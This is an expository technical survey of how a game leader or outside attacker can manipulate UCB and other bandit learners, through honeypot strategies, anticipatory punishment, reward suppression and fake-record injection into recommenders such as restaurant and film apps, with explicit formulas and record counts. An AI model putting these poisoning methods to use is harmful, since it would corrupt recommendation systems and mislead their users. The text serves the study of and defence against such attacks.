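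A wrong response here also lowers the leader's payoff as far as possible, to zero. Bulinski and colleagues show that when leader payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range, a game is unlikely to have a mixed optimum at which the wrong response lowers the leader's payoff only slightly. The baseline leader in the random ten-by-ten games may therefore have had the same problem, though the published results don't include the Stackelberg values needed to check.

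### What the honeypot contributed

The reverting leader returned to the baseline leader's mixture, 0.909. Subtracting the 3,525 trap rounds from its total and dividing by 0.909 gives 161,345 further rounds in which the follower chose column 1. That is 83% of the rounds after the escape, compared with 52% for the baseline.

The difference comes from the surplus reward that the honeypot added to column 1's record. At the escape, column 1's total was about 324 higher than if every sample had given a reward of 0.50005. By the end of the run, column 1 had 165,871 samples, which diluted the surplus, but it still raised the column's mean by about 0.002, twenty times the true gap between the columns. With the surplus included, both columns' indices come to 0.5037 at the end, so the surplus accounts for the whole shift towards column 1.

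By the time of the escape, the deceptive leader was about 1,450 ahead of the baseline. The remaining 53,700, or 97% of the published advantage, built up while both leaders were playing the same mixture. The honeypot was valuable as a tie-breaker because the baseline leader had none.

A shorter honeypot shows that this has little to do with the profit condition. Suppose the leader switches right after the two opening rounds, which passes the test with a surplus of about 26. By the escape, 308 rounds later, column 1's mean has fallen to 0.452 and the surplus has become a deficit of about 15, whereas the long honeypot left a surplus of 324. If the leader then reverts to 0.909, the deficit tips the near-tie towards column 2. The leader ends with about 89,000, which is 6,000 less than the baseline even though the plan passes the test. A plan that fails the test earns 55,000 more than the baseline.

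The tie-breaking effect of a fixed-length honeypot also fades as the run gets longer. If the leader reverted to exactly 10/11, the surplus from the long honeypot would give column 1 about 82% of the rounds in a run of 200,000, but only 65% in a run of two million.

### An open leader who breaks the tie

A leader can break the tie without deception by playing row 2 slightly less often. An open leader is one that plays the same fixed mixture in every round. The baseline was the only open leader that Kocabay and colleagues ran. The totals below are therefore calculated for their game, using their c, their number of rounds, and the same balance of indices that reproduces their baseline figure.

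| Probability of row 2 | Follower's gap in favour of column 1 | Rounds on column 2 | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 (the baseline) | 0.0001 | 95,480 | 95,009 |
| 0.908 | 0.0012 | 53,400 | 133,100 |
| 0.907 | 0.0023 | 30,600 | 153,700 |
| 0.905 | 0.0045 | 13,100 | 169,200 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 3,600 | 176,700 |
| 0.89 | 0.021 | 960 | 177,100 |
| 0.88 | 0.032 | 430 | 175,600 |

Lowering the probability from 0.909 to 0.907 is enough for the leader to earn more than the deceptive leader's 150,188. At 0.89, the gap is 0.021, and the number of rounds lost to exploration is about 1,100 by the simple formula c² ln T / g² and about 960 by the fuller calculation. Either way, the leader earns about 177,000, which is 97% of the ceiling and 27,000 more than the deceptive leader. The best fixed mixture is near 0.895 and earns about 177,500.

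This is also the fairer comparison, because the follower in the experiment doesn't respond as the static benchmark assumes. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis instead define their benchmarks as the best total over all sequences of leader play, evaluating each sequence against the responses it would induce in the learner. A leader that knows the payoffs and the learning rule, as the deceptive leader does, could find 0.89 with a few lines of arithmetic.

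The comparison also separates the effect of the trap from the effect of the tie. If the deceptive leader runs the same honeypot and trap but then reverts to 0.89 instead of 0.909, its total rises from about 150,200 to about 176,800. That is still about 370 less than an open leader gets by playing 0.89 throughout. The inflated record saves the deceptive leader about 150 rounds of exploration, but the leader loses more during the honeypot than it gains from the trap and the saved exploration combined.

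All of these totals depend on the rewards being noiseless. With c = 0.2 and noisy rewards, a follower could draw a few bad samples of column 1 early on and then neglect it for a very long time, whichever leader it faced. An open leader facing such a follower would want a gap wider than 0.021, or a way to raise the follower's estimate of column 1 after a bad start.

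## A leader that anticipates each exploratory choice

The honeypot leader and the open leader both pick their strategies without predicting the follower's next action. Because the index rule is deterministic, a leader that knows the follower's record and c can predict that action. It can then play one strategy when the follower is about to choose the target and another when the follower is about to explore a rival.

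A leader that does this needs no honeypot. In the two-by-two game it earns 199,997 in 200,000 rounds.

### The steering condition

Suppose the leader wants to play strategy x whenever the follower chooses the target, and let u be the follower's payoff from the target against x. For each rival action, let p be the punishment payoff, the lowest payoff that any leader strategy gives the follower for that action. A single row always achieves this minimum, because a mixture's payoff is an average of its rows' payoffs.

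In each round, the leader computes the follower's next choice. If it is the target, the leader plays x. If it is a rival, the leader plays the row that gives that rival its punishment payoff p. Without noise, the target's empirical mean is then always u, and each rival's is always its own p.

Steering works when u is greater than the punishment payoff of every rival. To see how often the follower still strays, take a rival with gap g = u − p that the follower has pulled n times, and let N be the target's pull count. The follower pulls the rival again in round t only if

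p + c · √(ln t / n) ≥ u + c · √(ln t / N)

The last term is positive, so the rival's bonus must exceed g, which means

n < c² ln t / g²

The follower therefore pulls the rival fewer than 1 + c² ln T / g² times over T rounds. This is the usual bound for a worse arm in an ordinary bandit problem. The follower faces such a problem because, although the leader changes its strategy from round to round, it always answers the same action in the same way, so each action has a fixed mean.

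The condition is also necessary, except in the case of ties. If some rival's punishment payoff p is higher than u, the leader can't push that rival's mean below p. The same argument with the roles exchanged then limits the target to about c² ln T / (p − u)² pulls.

### Why the leader gets at least the Stackelberg value

Under a Stackelberg commitment x, the target action must give the follower at least as much reward as any other action does against x. Steering requires only that the target's reward under x exceed the lowest reward the leader could hold each other action to. That lowest reward is never more than the action's reward against x, so every Stackelberg commitment satisfies the steering condition, except possibly when there is a tie.

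A tie arises only if, under x, some rival's payoff is already at its punishment level and the follower is indifferent between that rival and the target. The leader can usually break the tie by mixing in a little of a strategy that gives the follower a higher payoff from the target. This fails only in degenerate games, for example when a rival gives the follower 0.5 whatever the leader does and the target never gives more than that. Outside such games, the leader can get at least the strong Stackelberg value per round in the long run, or come arbitrarily close to it.

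For each possible target, the leader maximises its own payoff over x by solving a small linear program, subject to u being at least the highest punishment payoff among the rivals. The best result over all targets can be called the steering value.

In a long run without noise, no other plan can do much better. When the follower last chose an action it has chosen many times, that action's index was at least as high as every other action's. No action's mean can be below its punishment payoff, so the chosen action's mean was at least the highest punishment payoff minus the action's bonus, which was small by then. This mean is what the follower earns from the action against the leader's average strategy over the rounds in which the follower chose it, so that average strategy satisfies the linear program's requirement up to a small error. The leader's average payoff can therefore exceed the steering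 value by at most order √(ln T / T). This bound also covers plans that change strategy over time, such as honeypots.

### The two-by-two game

Here x is row 2, which gives the follower 0.45 for column 1. The leader punishes column 2 by playing row 1, which gives the follower 0, so the gap g is 0.45. With c = 0.2 and T = 200,000, c² ln T / g² is 2.4, so the follower can try column 2 at most three times.

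The follower first tries column 2 in the opening rounds, when it samples each column once. Column 2's index is then 0.2 · √(ln t), and it passes column 1's index in round 301, when the two are 0.4778 and 0.4776. The leader anticipates this and plays row 1 for that round, so the follower gets a second zero from column 2. The leader then returns to row 2. The follower tries column 2 again near round 29,550, gets a third zero, and would not try it again until about round four million.

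The leader earns 1 in all the other rounds, or 199,997 in total. That is about 18,000 more than the strong Stackelberg value would give over the same rounds, and almost 50,000 more than the honeypot leader earned in Kocabay and colleagues' published run. The anticipating leader gives the follower 0 for trying column 2, whereas their leader that kept playing row 2 after the escape gave it 0.55.

A larger exploration constant shortens a honeypot's lock-in but barely reduces what the leader earns with this plan. With c = √2, the follower tries column 2 about 115 times in 200,000 rounds, and the leader earns about 199,885.

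The follower earns 0.45 whenever it chooses column 1 and 0 whenever it chooses column 2, so its record isn't misleading in the way a honeypot's is. The leader carries out its threat each time the follower tries column 2, and the bonus determines how often that happens. The follower still does badly by the usual measure of regret, which holds the leader's rows fixed. It earned about 90,000, while choosing column 2 in every round would have earned about 110,000 against the same rows. But if the follower had always chosen column 2, the leader would have played row 1 every time and the follower would have earned nothing.

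### Matching pennies and deterministic learners

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The follower earns 1 if the coins match, and the leader earns 1 if they don't. The strong Stackelberg value is 0.5, because any predictable leader loses to a follower that best-responds. A leader that can predict a UCB follower wins every round by showing the opposite side.

Both punishment payoffs are 0 here, so the follower splits its choices evenly between the two sides. The tie doesn't hurt the leader, which earns 1 whichever side the follower shows. The follower earns nothing over 20,000 rounds, but showing heads every time against the same leader choices would have won 10,000 of them.

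Every deterministic learner, including UCB, can suffer regret that grows in proportion to T against an opponent that knows its rule. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a short construction for any number of actions. When the learner picks action 1, the opponent assigns a loss of 0 to action 2 and 1 to all the others. When the learner picks any other action, the opponent assigns a loss of 0 to action 1 and 1 to all the others. The learner therefore loses 1 in every round, for a total of T. Exactly one of actions 1 and 2 has zero loss in each round, so one of them has a total loss of at most T/2, and the learner's regret is at least T/2.

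The gap can be wider with more actions. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states that for any deterministic algorithm choosing among K actions over T rounds, some sequence of losses gives the algorithm a total loss of T while the best action's total is at most T/K. An opponent can produce such a sequence by assigning a loss of 1 to the action it knows the learner will pick in each round and 0 to all others. The learner must pick some action at most T/K times, so that action's total loss is at most T/K.

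*Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) attributes the impossibility result to Cover and applies it to UCB. It notes that a rule with no regret in a stationary problem may still have large regret against an adversary. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised bandit algorithms.

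UCB can have linear regret even when nobody reacts to its choices. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) constructs a problem with changing rewards in which UCB's regret is above 0.3 × (1 − 1/K) × T in long enough runs. With two arms, that is 15% of T. The opponent in matching pennies causes regret of 50% of T, so anticipation makes the worst case considerably worse.

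A leader in a game has less freedom than the adversary in these theorems, because it can't set each action's payoff separately. Matching pennies happens to have the payoffs that the construction needs. In the two-by-two game, though, the leader can only make the follower's choice worse than the alternative by 0.10 or by 1, and in nearly all rounds the difference is 0.10.

### Threats in repeated games

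*Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (Averboukh, 2014) gives a condition close to the steering condition, for a leader that announces a reaction to each possible follower action instead of a fixed strategy. With one follower, the leader can induce a given pair of actions exactly when the follower's payoff from that pair is at least the highest of its punishment payoffs. The steering condition differs only in requiring "more than" instead of "at least". The paper's proof uses the same rule, in which the leader gives the desired response to the desired action and the harshest response to any other.

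Averboukh also proved that such a leader never does worse than an ordinary Stackelberg leader, and gave an example in which it does better. Both players choose a number between −1 and 1. The leader's payoff is its own number minus the follower's, and the follower's payoff is the sum of the two. If the leader commits to a fixed number, the follower plays 1, so the leader gets at most 0. If the leader instead answers −1 with 1, and everything else with −1, the follower can get at most 0, and −1 is one of the choices that achieves this. The leader gets 2 if the follower chooses −1.

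Averboukh's leader can react because it responds to the follower's action. Against a UCB learner, prediction does the same job.

Yu and Chen published the condition for a game with the roles reversed, where the learner moves first and the manipulator second. The manipulator therefore sees each action before responding and doesn't have to predict it. In their example, the learner chooses between two actions. If the manipulator best-responded, the first action would give the learner 0.3 and the manipulator 0.1, and the second would give the learner 0.2 and the manipulator 1. Instead, the manipulator answers the first action with a response that gives the learner only 0.1. The learner then settles on the second action, and the manipulator gets 1 per round.

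Their algorithm finds the best manipulation by going through the action pairs in descending order of the manipulator's payoff. It stops at the first pair that gives the learner more than it would get from the manipulator's most harmful response to each of its other actions. They proved that this manipulation is at least as good for the manipulator as the Stackelberg outcome. In simulations of a game with five actions per player and random payoffs, the manipulator gained about 0.22 more per round than it would have by best-responding. Their result covers any no-regret learner, including randomised ones, because the manipulator moves second. An attacker that secretly replaces a learner's chosen action with another succeeds under a similar condition.

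If the players move at the same time and the follower is rational rather than a UCB learner, threats are weaker. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022) studies a leader that commits to a plan for all T rounds, which the follower knows and best-responds to. The leader prescribes a sequence of action pairs, ordered from worst to best for the follower, and punishes any deviation for the rest of the game. But it can't tell in advance which action a deviating follower will take, so it needs a single mixed strategy that is harsh on all of them. In the two-by-two game, the harshest such mixture still lets the follower earn 0.5, and a rational follower won't accept less than that on average, whereas a UCB follower accepts 0.45.

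How much difference this makes to the leader depends on the game. The table gives the leader's highest long-run average payoff. The prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs from Collina and colleagues: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

| Game | Strong Stackelberg value | With threats, against a rational follower | With anticipation, against a UCB follower |
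|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two game | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a committed leader gets only 1 because the follower always does better by defecting. An anticipating leader can hold the follower's payoff from defecting to 1, so cooperation has to give the follower only slightly more than 1. The leader can therefore defect in almost two thirds of the rounds in which the follower cooperates. The rational follower gives up just as much, because defection is the leader's harshest reply to either action, so the leader can punish just as harshly without knowing which action is coming.

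The leader's average of 4.33 is a limit, since the gap would be zero there. With payoffs divided by 5 to fit the range from 0 to 1, c = 0.2 and 200,000 rounds, the leader's best compromise is to cooperate with probability 0.36 when the follower is about to cooperate. The follower then defects in roughly 1,500 rounds, and the leader averages about 4.25.

### A punishment that comes one round late

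A leader without a prediction could wait until the follower tries a rival action and punish it in the next round. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone tested such a strategy, called Godfather, against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Godfather plays its part in an outcome that is good for both players if the opponent played its part in the previous round. Otherwise, it plays the strategy that most limits the opponent's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is tit-for-tat.

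Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Godfather averaged 2.95 against a Q-learner that could remember its own previous action, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation. Against a Q-learner without that memory, it averaged 1.38. Godfather punishes a defection one round later, so a learner that doesn't connect the two rounds can't learn that defection leads to punishment. A first defection earns 5 and the next earns 1, for an average of 3, the same as cooperation.

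A UCB follower also keeps no record linking a later punishment to the action that provoked it. An anticipating leader avoids this problem by punishing in the same round, so the follower records the low reward under that action.

A late punishment can still be enough if it is harsh relative to what the follower gains first. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game plays row 1 whenever the follower's last choice was column 2, and row 2 otherwise. Each visit to column 2 then begins with a reward of 0.55, which raises the column's index, so the follower stays for another round and gets 0. Column 2 ends each visit with a mean of 0.275, well below 0.45. With c = 0.2, the follower makes eight such visits in 200,000 rounds. The leader also loses a round after each visit, when it is still playing row 1, and it earns 199,976. Being able to predict the follower's choices therefore gains the leader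 only 21 rounds in this game, but much more in matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the leader must know

The leader needs to know its own payoffs to choose a target, and the follower's payoffs to check the steering condition and find the harshest row for each rival. To predict the follower's next choice, it also needs to know the follower's pull counts, empirical means and c. In the plan of Kocabay and colleagues, the leader uses this information to time a single switch, but it could also use it to steer in every round.

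If rewards have no noise, the leader only needs to see the follower's actions. It can count them, and because it knows which strategy it played in each round, it can calculate every reward and every mean. If rewards are noisy, it can only estimate the means. Kocabay and colleagues propose that such a leader use a confidence interval for each mean and end the honeypot only when the target's lowest plausible index is above every rival's highest plausible index. An anticipating leader has a harder task because it has to predict the particular rounds in which the follower will explore. For example, if the follower's first sample of column 2 were 0.05 instead of 0, with column 1's mean still at 0.45, the follower would next try column 2 in round 126 instead of round 301.

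A wrong value of c causes the same kind of error. If the leader believes that c is 0.2 when it is really 0.21, the follower tries column 2 in round 204, while the leader is playing row 2, and gets 0.55. The leader could have detected this risk using the margin that Kocabay and colleagues derive for a misjudged c. With an error of up to 0.01, a prediction for that round is safe only if column 1's lead exceeds 0.025, and the leader calculates a lead of 0.021.

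The mistake does little harm, though. The leader sees that the follower chose column 2 and correctly expects it to do so again, because the column's index has gone up. The leader plays row 1, and the follower goes back to column 1. The leader can also now estimate c closely, because a follower that stays with column 1 in round 203 and leaves it in round 204 must have a c between 0.2099 and 0.2101. With the leader's estimate corrected, the follower tries column 2 five times in 200,000 rounds instead of three. A leader that never corrected its estimate would keep giving the follower good samples of column 2 at the start of later visits.

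Not knowing the learner's payoffs is a more serious obstacle. A manipulator that sees both players' noisy rewards can learn the payoffs during play. Yu and Chen proved that their version of this manipulator departs from its best manipulation in only about ln T rounds against a suitably exploring UCB learner. But Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar proved in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) that a leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs at the start can't steer every no-regret learner even to the Stackelberg value.

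### Noise and ties

Even when rewards are noisy, the leader can predict the follower's choice if it can see the follower's means, because the choice is a fixed function of the follower's record. And because the leader always answers the same action in the same way, the expected reward of each action never changes, which is the condition under which Auer and colleagues proved their bound for UCB1. The bound that makes UCB attractive in ordinary bandit problems therefore also guarantees that steering works. In the two-by-two game with c = √2 and rewards between 0 and 1, it limits column 2 to about 487 pulls on average over 200,000 rounds, so the leader's expected total is at least 199,500.

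The bound doesn't cover c = 0.2. But the anticipating leader runs less risk than an open leader that the follower will neglect the target after a bad start, because its gap is 0.45 instead of about 0.02. The follower would have to get rewards close to 0 from column 1 before column 2 looked as good. If that happened, the leader could play row 1 the next time the follower chose column 1, adding a reward near 1 to that column's record.

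Ties are the only other source of uncertainty about a UCB follower's choice. All actions tie at the start, so if the follower picks its first action at random, the leader has to guess. In the two-by-two game, the leader can play row 1 in the first round. If the follower starts with column 2, that column gets its zero. If the follower starts with column 1, the leader loses one round.

In matching pennies, random tie-breaking wins the follower only one round when c = √2 or c = 0.2. Two columns with equal counts and only zero rewards tie repeatedly, and the follower has an even chance of winning at each tie. After it wins, one column has a total of 1 and the other a total of 0, so their indices can be equal only if the difference between the bonuses exactly cancels the difference between the average rewards, which is a fraction. This never happens for these values of c, because the natural logarithm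 of a whole number above 1 is transcendental. The leader therefore predicts every later choice. To stay unpredictable, a learner has to randomise its choices even when there is no tie.

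## Outsiders who alter rewards or add false records

A leader in a game can only give the learner rewards that its own actions produce, and it must act before seeing the learner's choice. An attacker positioned between the learner and its environment can instead wait to see which arm the learner pulled and what reward came back, then change that reward before the learner records it.

### Lowering the rivals' rewards

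*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented the first attack of this kind on UCB. In one of its examples, a news site chooses articles with a bandit algorithm, and someone who can tamper with the click data could make the site keep showing one article to a particular group of readers.

The learner uses c = 3σ, where σ is the scale of the noise in the rewards. The attacker knows σ but not the true mean of any arm. It wants the learner to pull a target arm in nearly every round, and it tries to keep the total size of its changes to the rewards small.

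An attacker who knew the true means could simply subtract a little more than the rival's lead over the target whenever the learner pulled a rival. The learner would then face an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. Subtracting a fixed guess also works, but only if the guess is larger than the biggest lead. Jun and colleagues' attacker works from the averages so far instead. It leaves the first pull of each arm alone. After that, each time the learner pulls a rival, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that gives

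rival's mean ≤ target's mean − 2β(N) − m

Here N is the target's pull count and m is a margin of the attacker's choosing. The term β(N) allows for error in the averages. With K arms and an accepted failure probability δ, it is

β(N) = √((2σ² / N) · ln(π²KN² / 3δ))

The attacker never alters the target's rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target's mean never falls by more than 2β(N) afterwards, so the target keeps a lead of at least m.

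Jun and colleagues proved that the learner then pulls each rival at most 2 + 9σ² ln T / m² times. Apart from the 2, this is the familiar c² ln T / g², with c = 3σ and the attacker's margin m in place of the gap g. The attacker changes the reward on each of these pulls by roughly the rival's true lead plus m, so the total change also grows in proportion to ln T.

In their simulation, two arms had normally distributed rewards and the attacker targeted the worse one. The learner pulled that arm in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, it pulled the arm 156 times. Most of the total deduction came near the beginning. The first deductions are large, partly because β(N) is large while the target has few records, and they keep the other arm's index low for a long time.

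### Why raising the target costs more

The attacker could also raise the target's rewards instead of lowering the rivals'. Suppose a rival leads the target by 0.2. An attacker who suppresses the rival lowers its reward by slightly more than 0.2 each time the learner pulls it, which happens less often the better the attack works. An attacker who promotes the target raises its reward by slightly more than 0.2 each time the learner pulls the target. If the attack works, that is almost every round, so over ten million rounds the changes add up to more than two million. Jun and colleagues point out that the total change needed for promotion is therefore necessarily linear in T, the number of rounds.

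An attacker can't avoid the problem by inflating the target's rewards for a while and then stopping, because genuine rewards soon dilute the inflated average, as they do after a honeypot. But a rival action's low average doesn't change while the learner isn't choosing it. The anticipating leader exploits the same asymmetry through legal play, using punishment payoffs instead of deducting from rewards.

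### One large deduction

With a larger margin m, the attacker must change the reward more at each rival pull, but the learner makes fewer of those pulls. Jun and colleagues found that an attacker who knows T in advance does best with m of order σ · √(ln T), which reduces the total size of the changes to order Kσ · √(ln T). They left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could do as well.

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, showed that it can, apart from factors of order ln ln T. The attacker follows the same rule but replaces the fixed margin with 3σ · eⁿ, where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the rival. After one pull, the margin exceeds the rival's bonus until at least about round 1,600. After two, it does so until ln t reaches 109, which no real run will reach. In general, the learner pulls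 each rival at most about ½ ln ln T times.

An earlier version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), has a simple explanation of the lower cost. Suppose the learner pulls a rival k times in the whole run, and the rival's true lead is Δ. To keep the learner away until round T, the attacker has to lower the rival's mean by Δ plus the rival's bonus. Lowering a mean over k records takes k times as much in total deductions, so the cost is

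k · (Δ + 3σ · √(ln T / k)) = kΔ + 3σ · √(k ln T)

Both terms grow with k, so the attacker deducts the least in total by making a single large deduction at k = 1. In Zuo's experiments, with two arms and a million rounds, the total deductions were as follows.

| Noise σ | Rival's lead Δ | Attack of Jun and colleagues | Zuo's attack | One-deduction estimate, Δ + 3σ · √(ln T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
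| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 23.3 |

The learner pulled the rival at most twice in each trial. Zuo's attack changes the rewards by a total of at most about a third more than the estimate, and the rival's lead now hardly matters when the noise is large.

Zuo also proved that the total change an attacker must make to this learner's rewards grows at least as fast as √(ln T). If T is large enough and the changes total less than Δ + 0.22σ · √(ln T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the better arm in more than 1/26 of the rounds. With σ = 1 and Δ = 1, that threshold is 0.8 at a million rounds, while the changes made by the attack total 15.9. The theorem therefore settles the growth rate but leaves the amount needed largely undetermined.

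### Learners that explore at random

An ε-greedy learner usually pulls the arm with the best average, but with a small probability that falls over time, it picks an arm at random. In the version Zuo analyses, the learner explores each arm with probability a/t in round t, for a constant a. Over T rounds, it therefore pulls each rival about a · ln T times, however bad the rival's record is.

Every such pull brings a new genuine reward, which the attacker has to cancel. A single large deduction may leave the rival's average very low, but it doesn't reduce the number of later pulls. Zuo proved that an attacker who changes rewards by a total of less than aΔ ln T / 6 fails with probability 0.8, meaning that the learner pulls the better arm in more than a quarter of the rounds of a long run. The total change needed to attack ε-greedy therefore grows as ln T, compared with √(ln T) for UCB. An attack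 on ε-greedy can still be very effective. In a 10,000-round simulation by Jun and colleagues, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times with the attack and 6 times without it.

Random choice alone doesn't make a learner harder to attack. Thompson sampling, another standard bandit algorithm, draws a random value for each arm from a distribution centred on the arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Zuo found that attacking it also takes only about √(ln T) in total manipulation, because a bad enough record makes a high draw very unlikely. ε-greedy is harder to attack because its rate of exploration doesn't depend on the record. Zuo's proposed defences likewise give every arm a minimum probability of selection that never falls to zero.

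The difference in growth rates only matters in long runs. Suppose a = 1, the run lasts a million rounds, and a rival leads by a tenth of σ. Cancelling that lead about 14 times requires changing rewards by a total of only 1.4σ, plus whatever the noise adds, while overcoming UCB's bonus requires about 11σ. When leads are small and rewards are noisy, an attacker may have to change rewards more for UCB than for the other learner in any run of realistic length.

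### Adding false records

The attack on UCB that uses the fewest records needs a reward that most real systems would reject. To keep the learner away from a rival action for a million rounds with only one record, the attacker has to set that record's reward about 11σ below the target action's mean. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and σ is 0.5, that gap is 5.6, more than five times the whole range.

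*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more realistic attacker. In its example, an app recommends restaurants and learns from customers' ratings. An attacker can't change real customers' ratings, but it can post ratings from fake accounts. In the model, each false record names an arm and gives a reward within the permitted range. The learner treats false records like any others, so each one changes the arm's sample mean and adds one to both the arm's pull count and the round number. The attacker can add records at any time for any arm, including arms the learner isn't choosing.

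The attack depends on what Zeng and colleagues call the suppression lemma. The learner again uses c = 3σ. Suppose that a rival has N records, genuine and false together, and that

rival's mean ≤ target's mean − 2β − 3σδ₀

where β is the error allowance for the target's current pull count and δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses. The rival's records stay the same until the learner pulls it again, so in a later round t its index is at most

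target's mean − 2β − 3σδ₀ + 3σ · √(ln t / N)

While ln t < Nδ₀², the last term is smaller than 3σδ₀, and the rival's index is below the target's old mean minus 2β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target's mean never falls below that level, and its index is higher than its mean. The learner therefore doesn't try the rival again before round exp(Nδ₀²).

This is the formula for holding a follower to the end of a run, solved for time instead of the number of bad samples. The exponential appears because the bonus grows with ln t, which increases very slowly. With σ = 0.5 and δ₀ = 0.2, the required margin is 0.3, and the guarantee is as follows.

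| Records of the rival, N | The learner stays away until at least round |
|---|---|
| 100 | 55 |
| 200 | 2,981 |
| 300 | 163,000 |
| 346 | 1.02 million |
| 400 | 8.9 million |
| 700 | 1.4 trillion |

The first row gives no protection, because a rival can't have 100 records by round 55. After that, each additional 58 records multiplies the time by ten, as long as the margin stays at 0.3.

Adding false records is the clearest way to exploit the learner's confidence bound. The bonus is supposed to shrink as evidence about an arm accumulates, and the learner counts false records as evidence. Each false record lowers the rival arm's estimated mean and shrinks the bonus that would have led the learner to try the arm again. An attacker who alters rewards can only lower the mean, because the learner's own pulls determine the count. Even so, the bonus is the learner's only reason to return to the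 arm, as it is after a honeypot.

### How many false records, and how low

In their basic attack, Zeng and colleagues wait until the learner has pulled a rival ln T / δ₀² times, which is 346 for a million rounds at δ₀ = 0.2. They then add a batch of records with the lowest permitted reward, r_min. Let ℓ be the level the rival's mean has to reach, which is the target's mean minus 2β and the margin. The size of the batch is

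346 × (rival's mean − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min)

For a rival with a mean of 0.8 and r_min = 0, this is 1,038 records if ℓ is 0.2 but 5,190 if ℓ is 0.05. The false records can be any mixture whose average is below ℓ, although a higher average takes more records.

The attack works only if r_min is below ℓ, since otherwise no number of valid records could bring the rival's mean down far enough. For their theorem, Zeng and colleagues assume that r_min is at most μ − 3β(1) − 3σδ₀, where μ is the target's true mean and β(1) is the error allowance for a single record. This is a very strong assumption. With σ = 0.5, ten arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) is 1.8, so the target's mean would have to be at least 5.7 above the lowest permitted reward, which is impossible if rewards are 0 or 1. They note that a weaker condition is enough in practice, namely that r_min is below the target's current mean minus 2β, by some margin,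 when the attacker adds the records. By then the target may have thousands of records and so a much smaller β.

They tested the attack with the same settings on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Each film was an arm that gave a reward of 0 or 1 with a probability based on its ratings, and the least popular film was the target. Over a million rounds, the learner chose the target 99.68% of the time. Most of the other 3,200 or so rounds came from waiting, since 346 genuine pulls of each of the nine other films add up to 3,114.

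For comparison, a second attacker added the same number of false records with the same rewards for each film, but at random times. The learner then chose the target 0.02% of the time, or about 200 times in a million rounds. An unattacked learner with this exploration constant would pull an arm that trails the best arm by 0.4 about as often. Timing matters because a batch of false records that can outweigh 346 genuine ones has almost no effect once there are several hundred thousand.

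The attacker can still succeed when there is a limit on how quickly it can add records. In a second version of the attack, each batch contains at most ten records per arm, and the attacker has to wait between batches. It uses the index formula to calculate how long a partly suppressed rival will stay below the target, and adds the next batch before then. This version also reached 99.68%.

The attack is weaker if the learner receives genuine feedback about arms it didn't choose. Customers of a restaurant app might rate places the app never recommended, and those ratings dilute the false ones. Zeng and colleagues show that if the number of such ratings is a vanishing share of T, the attack still succeeds with a number of false records that is also a vanishing share of T. If the genuine ratings keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding false records at a steady rate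 too. Their model also assumes that the learner accepts every record without checking it, and they leave filtering and auditing to later work.

### When the attacker has to promote the target

Suppressing a rival requires a gap between the target's mean reward and r_min, the lowest permitted reward, because the rival's mean cannot fall below r_min. If the gap is d, each rival needs about c² ln T / d² records, and this number grows without bound as d approaches zero.

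Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, work out what an attacker should do in that case. Their learner starts with a log of old records, as a recommender system often does, and the attacker can add false records only to this log, before the learner makes its first choice. The attacker wants the learner to choose the target in every round after launch, using as few false records as possible.

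Suppose the target's true mean is at the bottom of the range and the attacker wants to keep its average at least h above r_min until round T. The learner will collect nearly T genuine rewards close to r_min, so the attacker needs about hT/R records with the highest permitted reward, where R is the width of the range. It also has to suppress K − 1 rivals, each with about 9σ² ln T / h² records. The total is

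hT/R + 9σ²(K − 1) ln T / h²

A larger h makes promotion more expensive and suppression cheaper. The total is smallest when

h = (18Rσ²(K − 1) ln T / T)^(1/3)

At that value, the first term is twice the second, so two thirds of the false records promote the target and one third suppress its rivals. The total number of false records is of order T^(2/3) · (K ln T)^(1/3). Zeng and colleagues proved that, when the target is close enough to the bottom, no successful attack can use fewer false records to leading order, and that any attack matching this total must, with high probability, divide its records in the same way.

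Jun and colleagues found that promoting a target action normally requires a total change to rewards that grows linearly with T, because the attacker has to make up a fixed gap in every round. Here the attacker also pushes the rivals' rewards close to the bottom of the range, so the target needs only a small increase, which shrinks as T grows.

The attack still needs many false records in runs of ordinary length. With ten arms, σ = 0.5, rewards between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, h is 0.082. The attacker needs about 82,000 records for the target and 41,000 for the rivals, or 12% of the run. In a run of a billion rounds, the share is 1.4%. If the attacker knew that the target's mean was 0.5, suppression alone would take only about 1,100 records.

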